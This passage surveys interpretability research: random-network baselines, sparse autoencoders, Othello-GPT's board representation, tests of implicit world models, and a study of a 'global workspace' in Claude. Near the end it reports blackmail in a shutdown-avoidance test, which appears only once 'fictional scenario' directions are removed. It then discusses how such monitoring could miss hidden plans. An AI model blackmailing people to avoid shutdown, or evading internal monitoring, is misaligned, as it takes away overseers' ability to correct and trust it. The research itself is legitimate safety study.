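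Fully trained networks also concentrated their activations in a few directions on these tasks, sometimes more than the random ones did. A better test of the account is whether random networks fail when a task needs more dimensions. Zhong and Andreas created small target Transformers of different widths and trained the embeddings and unembedding of a random network to reproduce the targets' outputs. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then to 32.

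Memorisation is another task that a network can't do well using only a few directions. Zhong and Andreas generated 262,144 arbitrary associations between a pair of numbers and a third number, each requiring 9 bits to store. A fully trained network of width 128 memorised 80.5 per cent of them, while one with random layers memorised 4.5 per cent. The random network also stored less per trainable weight, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88, so its smaller number of trainable weights doesn't explain the difference.

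Natural language was difficult too. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 reached a cross-entropy loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained network of width 32. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random network generated mostly grammatical sentences about the character in the prompt, but the stories made little sense.

### Freezing one kind of component

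Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze less of the network. They trained Llama-style Transformers from scratch in three restricted versions:

- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at random values and trains everything else.
- Frozen-MLP keeps the MLPs at random values and trains everything else.
- MixiT replaces the attention scores with a fixed random matrix, so the amount that one position receives from another never depends on the text.

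In the table, "repeated lookup" means following a chain of several retrieval steps. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. The last two rows come from the same kind of memorisation task that Zhong and Andreas used.

| Test | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Repeated lookup | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
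| Loss on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web text | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Associations memorised | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Bits per trainable weight | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

(The paper's running text swaps the last figures for Frozen-MLP and Frozen-QK, but the accuracies and weight counts agree with those given here.)

Frozen-QK and MixiT perform differently on retrieval because the position of the right answer changes with every prompt. A Frozen-QK head can learn to attend to a matching marker because training can still change the head's inputs. MixiT can't respond to a match, and its score of 11.24 per cent is no better than picking one of the listed values at random.

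Frozen-QK's perplexity is about 12 per cent higher than the standard model's on the educational text and about 34 per cent higher on Wikipedia text. Dong and colleagues describe its language modelling as surprisingly close to the standard model's, which is fair for the educational text but less so for Wikipedia. MixiT's perplexity is more than two and a half times the standard model's on both.

MixiT did well on tasks that didn't require finding a particular earlier token. It scored 100 per cent on ten-digit and modular addition, and 92.6 per cent on judging whether Yelp reviews were positive, compared with 90.6 per cent for the standard model. Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT to test whether a task needs attention that depends on the input. By that test, a high score on review sentiment is poor evidence of what learned attention does, because a model can get one with a fixed mixture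 of word vectors.

The memorisation results suggest that MLPs store most of the associations but learned attention helps. Freezing the queries and keys reduced the number of trainable weights by only about 8 per cent, yet the share of associations memorised fell from 100 to 69 per cent. The difference in capacity may be larger, since the standard model memorised everything and might have been able to store more.

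These results don't show that a pretrained model could work with its query and key matrices replaced by random ones. In Frozen-QK, the other weights adapted to the random matrices from the start of training, whereas those in a pretrained model adapted to learned matrices. These experiments are therefore relevant to pretrained models only as controls.

### When the random network is too weak a control

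A deep random network can also fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. Dong and colleagues repeated the embedding-only experiment on ten-digit addition with more layers. Accuracy was 100 per cent with 2 layers, 23.5 per cent with 8 and 22.9 per cent with 16. MixiT, which they designed to keep signals stable across layers, stayed at 100 per cent at all three depths.

They attribute the failure to rank collapse, in which the vectors for different tokens become more alike as they pass through random layers. On Wikipedia text, the average covariance between token vectors in the last layer rose from 0.002 in a 2-layer random network to 0.054 in a 32-layer one, while MixiT's stayed around 0.001. A pretrained 32-layer model could therefore beat its random control simply because its layers keep tokens distinguishable. Giving the random weights the same mean and spread as the pretrained ones,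 as Lu and colleagues did with GPT-2, removes some differences in scale but doesn't guarantee that signals pass through equally well.

### Sparse autoencoders on random Transformers

Random controls matter for methods that describe a network's activations as well as for task scores. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activation h from a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of which are zero:

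z = f(W(enc) h + b(enc))

reconstruction = W(dec) z + b(dec)

The function f keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry is called a latent, and each column of W(dec) is the direction its latent adds to the reconstruction. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to one concept, such as legal language.

There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages that activate a latent and write an explanation. They then test whether a language model can use the explanation to tell when the latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting version and with versions whose weights they had randomised to have the same means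 and variances as the trained weights.

The explanation scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. Scores fell close to chance in another control, which kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on each token having a consistent vector, which a random network's embeddings also provide.

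In an untrained network, for example, one latent was active on the word "papers". An explanation that names this word predicts the latent's activity well, but the layer may have done little more than pass the word's embedding along. To detect such cases, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens, which is low if only one or two tokens activate the latent. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, and some latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Random networks had mostly low-entropy latents at every depth. The average explanation score does not reflect this difference between trained and random networks.

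### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the opposite comparison, using activations from pretrained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B models and randomising part of the autoencoder. One version had fixed random decoder directions and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

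The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. Probing measures how accurately a single latent predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Editing measures how well changing latents alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others unchanged.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
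|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. But the close results on probing and editing come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoders on every measure. Across their tests on three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

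The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because training can move it toward directions that represent real concepts. Suppose w is a random direction and f is a perpendicular direction that represents a real concept, both of length 1. Training can move the decoder to 0.8w + 0.6f, which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. This version's good scores could therefore come partly from directions it learned.

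A separate test on artificial data is stronger evidence that good reconstruction isn't enough. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. One recovered 43 per cent of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mainly those active most often.

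### Pretrained layers and retrained embeddings

A random control can also reveal that an experiment's results combine two sources of success. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) asked whether pretraining teaches a model to identify who did what to whom. They pretrained four small Transformers on Wikipedia text, froze the layers, and trained a linear output layer to mark the part of a sentence that answers a question. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the output layer should mark "the dog".

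In the main experiment, they also retrained the token embeddings. In a stricter one, they froze every embedding except the one for the token that separates the question from the sentence. Scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct words. The columns give the number of weights in the layers.

| Embeddings | Layers | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
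| Retrained | Frozen, random | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Retrained | Frozen, pretrained | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Frozen | Frozen, random | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Frozen | Frozen, pretrained | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Retrained | Trained | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

Pretrained layers beat random ones by 12 to 19 points when the embeddings were retrained. The advantage fell to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models when the embeddings were frozen, and the smaller models showed no significant difference. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that the larger advantage comes from both what the layers learned in pretraining and the adaptation of the embeddings. They also note that a single trainable separator may not be enough to help the smallest models with the task's format, so a score near the random control doesn't prove that those models lack the information.

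In the largest model, retraining the embeddings added 13.1 points when the layers were pretrained and nothing when they were random, so the embeddings alone can't account for the gain. An embedding gives "dog" the same vector in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", so the layers have to determine which one did the biting. But the gain doesn't show that the layers already did this for ordinary text, because the new embeddings may have caused them to compute something new.

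## Can intermediate layers be treated as interpretable internal models?

The direction that makes GLM-5.2 call a dog a cat carries one piece of information. Saying that a layer contains an internal model is a much stronger claim. It means that parts of the layer's representation stand for parts of a situation, and that the network uses them to compute its output.

Suppose a text says that Anna put her key in the red box and then moved it to the blue one. For a layer to contain an internal model of this situation, it should meet four conditions:

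1. Researchers can read the parts of the situation from the layer, including where the key is.
2. Changing a part changes the output as a change in the situation would. If researchers alter the activations to put the key back in the red box, the network should predict that Anna will open the red box and that the blue one is empty.
3. The account explains most of the network's relevant behaviour, not just a few chosen answers.
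4. It still holds for new inputs, including unusual ones.

Probes test only the first condition, and most patching experiments test the second on one answer at a time. To test the other two, researchers need a task in which they know the whole situation and every correct output, such as a board game.

### A board inside a Transformer

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

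In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer Transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves and did not include the rules or the board.

On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version whose training games never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

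Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the shares of squares the probes got wrong:

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Random | 26.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Linear | Trained | 21.9% | 20.6% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| Nonlinear | Random | 25.5% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| Nonlinear | Trained | 11.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

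Always guessing "empty" would be wrong for 47 per cent of squares. A probe that identified occupied squares but guessed their colour would be wrong for about 23.5 per cent, and the linear probes did little better than that. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network, was far more accurate. A flexible probe can sometimes compute the answer itself, as the flexible mappings did in tests of causal abstraction. But this probe got about 26 per cent of squares wrong on a random network, so training must have created most of the information it used.

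*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that linear probes work after all if the labels distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, rather than black from white.

Let r be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc is black when r × t = 1. No linear probe can compute this from r and t, but a linear probe can read r directly. The network's representation seemed nonlinear because the researchers had described each disc as black or white, while the network encoded whether it belonged to the player about to move.

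### Flipping a disc

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in its activations and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They used the nonlinear probe to find the change. If x is the activation and L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, they repeatedly applied

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

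where α sets the size of each step. The network's weights and the probe stayed fixed.

Changing one layer was often not enough. In one example, a disc flipped after layer 5 returned to its original colour in the next layer, probably because attention could still use the unaltered activations at earlier moves. Repeating the change after every layer from the fourth to the last gave the best results.

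"Emergent World Representations" edited an Othello-playing network's activations to represent an altered board. If that board allowed N legal moves, the paper took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted every illegal move in that list and every legal move missing from it. On boards that can occur in a real game, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in the list counts as two errors because it displaces a legal one, so 0.12 means about six illegal moves per 100 boards.

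Li and colleagues also edited Othello-GPT's activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach. Its predictions of legal moves then averaged 0.06 errors per board, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is better evidence of an internal model than the results on reachable boards, because the network couldn't have learned the right moves for these boards from its training games. Nanda and colleagues could also steer the predictions by adding a vector for a disc's new owner to the activations, which makes it less likely that the effect depends on the complicated search through the probe that Li and colleagues used.

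Othello-GPT therefore meets the first two conditions well, and the board explains nearly all of its legal-move predictions in these tests. But Li and colleagues trained it on game moves, not on general text. Every token changes the board in a fixed way, 64 squares describe the whole situation, and the network only has to predict moves. There is no such complete list of what a language model would need to track when processing a novel, so researchers have no equivalent list to check it against.

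### One board or many local rules?

There is also some doubt about how general the board model is. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites work by jylin04 and colleagues (2024) that found the board model fragmented. The network may rely on many local rules instead of one general procedure for updating the board.

A local rule in Othello might cover a single line of three squares. For example, if a player moves to C4 when D4 holds an opponent's disc and E4 holds one of the player's own, the disc on D4 flips to the player's color. A general procedure would apply the same rule in every direction from every square, while a network with only local rules would need to learn each case separately.

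A large enough collection of local rules could produce the right board in nearly every game, so probes and flips would succeed with either kind of network. The two kinds would differ in rare positions, where some rules are missing or contradict each other. Random games almost never reach these positions, so accuracy on millions of random games is weak evidence that a network handles them correctly. This makes the fourth condition the hardest to establish.

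### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network can also predict legal steps without a map. For example, a town might have 100 four-way intersections, with every street open except one leading out of a single intersection. A model that ignores its position and picks a direction at random will choose an open street 99.75 per cent of the time, assuming it visits all intersections equally often.

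*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) proposes two tests that compare whole sequences. The tests treat the true situation as a finite automaton, which is a list of states and a rule for how each step leads from one state to another. According to the summary in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a model should treat histories that lead to the same state as equivalent and distinguish histories that allow different futures.

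In the town, going north and then east leads to the same intersection as going east and then north. The first test, sequence compression, requires a model to allow the same onward routes after both. The second test, sequence distinction, uses histories that end at different intersections. If a route is possible from only one of those intersections, the model has to allow it after the history that ends there and reject it after the other. The model that ignores its position passes the first test because it treats all histories alike, but it fails the second. A model that had memorised each journey separately could fail the first.

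Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to maps, games and logic puzzles. They found that models with incoherent internal maps could give good directions for taxi rides, but that the incoherence made them fragile when a journey required a detour. A coherent map would still work on a detour, which is an unusual route to a familiar place.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) test for a physical law instead of a map. Using what they call an inductive bias probe, they repeatedly fit a pretrained model to small artificial datasets that obey the law, then examine how it extrapolates to new inputs. If a model trained on planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should tend to extrapolate in ways that depend on the quantities in Newton's laws. The model predicted orbits well but failed this test. Accurate prediction didn't require the law, just as astronomers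 could predict planetary positions from Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained those ellipses with forces.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and conclude that all of them learned the layout of the board. The models reached up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and their board features were highly similar. This similarity makes it unlikely that the board representation in Othello-GPT was a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show how any of the models behaves in rare positions.

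Defenders can also answer that a network can fail a strict test of coherence and still have an internal model. A person can find the way around a city with a mental map that has a few streets wrong. A test that required a perfect map would count this person as having none, even though changing the map would change where the person went. The inductive bias probe is limited in a different way, because it measures what a model learns easily from new data, which may not be what the model uses for its original task. The two sequence tests apply only where researchers can write down the true states and transitions, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as their main limitation.

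Given these results, it is more useful to measure how much of a situation a model represents, and where that representation fails, than to decide whether the model has an internal model.

### A workspace in the middle layers

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has made the most ambitious recent claim about general language models, drawing on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is specialised and unconscious, while a small selection of information becomes available to many processes at once. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), describes this selection as the information people can report, control and reason with.

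*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that something similar exists in Claude. It uses the Jacobian lens, here with word directions averaged over 1,000 prompts and all later positions. Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part they can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. This component accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

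Lens readouts indicate that the J-space acts as a workspace from about layer 38 to layer 92 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by relative depth. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mainly show the next token. Because these boundaries come from the lens, the early layers could contain a workspace that it can't detect.

A separate test that didn't use the lens gave a similar starting point. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation or the other's and switched abruptly between them.

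### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another to test whether the model uses these directions in its reasoning. They expressed part of the activation as a combination of two word directions, then swapped the amounts of each and left the rest unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0 of "ant" would have 0 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap.

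One prompt was about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step like this, the answer changed as predicted 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

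Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number. The animal swap alone could not show this, because the "spider" direction might also contain the answer 8.

Gurnee and colleagues also constructed a direction for each unstated concept without the lens, from average activations. They divided it into its J-space component, which held about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as predicted in 90 questions:

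| Part swapped | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space in later layers. So the small component that the lens can read accounted for most of the effect in this kind of question.

A single change to an internal model should also alter the answers to different questions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to the matching prompts. Across sixteen such relations, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may process small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in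 the same layers but in directions that don't match the words.

In Opus 4.5, the lens also showed the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in the required order. The value 21 reached the top of the readout first, around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed the order. Csordás and colleagues had found no sign of such intermediate steps in the second half of Llama 3.1 8B. The results may differ because the models do, but residual erasure could also have missed calculations at the position that produces the answer, where Gurnee and colleagues took their readout.

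### Reasoning without the workspace

Much of what Claude does seems not to depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens could read "Spanish" in both cases, but that representation controlled only the model's answers about the language. The model must also represent the language in some form that the swap left intact.

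They then removed the ten most active word directions at every position, over narrower or wider ranges of layers. To avoid deleting the answer itself, they did not remove the direction for any word among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens. Accuracy on the questions with an unstated step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when they used the widest range of layers. Next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

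In tests on fourteen tasks, the same ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar or finding an answer in a passage. Scores on translation, summarising, analogies and open trivia questions fell well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space is necessary for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing.

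The type of answer may explain part of this difference. Most of the tasks on which the model still did well require choosing an answer or copying a phrase, while most of those on which it failed require it to produce its own answer. Song and colleagues found that removing layers looks much more harmful when models are tested on written answers. A result on GSM8K counts against this explanation, because the model was much less affected when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, even though writing gives it more chances to make a mistake. We'd expect this if the written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold in the J-space.

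Even in the tasks that depend on it, the J-space is a less complete internal model than the Othello board. The lens gives a list of words without showing how they relate, so a readout containing "dog", "child" and "bit" doesn't show who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that many concepts have no single-token name. The model may represent the relations in the same layers in a form that the lens can't read.

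### What outside researchers concluded

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited from researchers at other institutions, discusses the study's evidence and its comparison with the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, find many parallels between the model and the brain. They also point out that loops between brain regions sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a Transformer has no such loops within a forward pass. The study itself takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

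Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports in the same collection that he replicated the core claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models keep some intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the Jacobian lens gives useful access to it. He is less convinced by the details of the memory's structure, some of which may not apply to other models. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there.

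One successful replication makes it unlikely that the main result is specific to Claude. But the lens only weakly distinguished cats from dogs in the smaller Qwen3 models that Lee and colleagues tested, so researchers can't assume it will work on every model.

### Several explanations for one network

Even if a representation passes all these tests, researchers may not have found the computation the network performs, because a different explanation may pass the same tests.

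Take a network that computes XOR, so that it outputs "true" when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1 and the other is 0. The network adds up two quantities and outputs "true" if the total is greater than 0.5:

First pathway: (a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

Second pathway: max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

| a, b | First pathway | Second pathway | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
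| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

One pathway in the network computes "at least one, but not both", and the other computes "a without b, or b without a". If researchers delete either pathway, the other still gives the right output for every input. Someone who found only one pathway would have a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, but the algorithm they described would depend on which pathway they had found.

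Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that a trained network can have many different explanations that fit its behavior. They trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. Because the network was so small, they could test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations.

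They also tried the reverse order, first proposing two algorithms and then using interchange interventions to look for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. Passing an intervention test therefore did not establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was implemented.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

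These networks are tiny and aren't Transformers, so the number of valid explanations may be different in a language model. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model might have fewer because it performs many tasks with the same weights. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales needs to show why.

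### Useful without being unique

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that if an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, it doesn't have to be the only one that does so. Wu and colleagues gave a similar answer to critics of activation patching along a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to prevent its shutdown. It never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When they removed the J-space directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it did so in 13 of 180. This suggests that recognising the scenario as artificial had prevented some attempts. The result is useful even if these directions are only one of several ways to describe what the layers represent.

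For other purposes, the choice between explanations matters, because explanations that fit all the familiar cases can give different predictions for a new one. In the XOR network, both pathways fit all four inputs, but if a and b are both 0.5, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. An engineer who had found only the second pathway would predict "false", while the whole network outputs "true".

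Someone who inspects a model for hidden plans faces the same difficulty. Finding a plan with the lens, and changing the behaviour by removing it, is useful evidence even if the explanation isn't unique. But finding nothing doesn't rule out a plan, because the model may be following one in a form that the lens doesn't detect. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, because training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it became automatic and bypassed the J-space, as writing in Spanish did.
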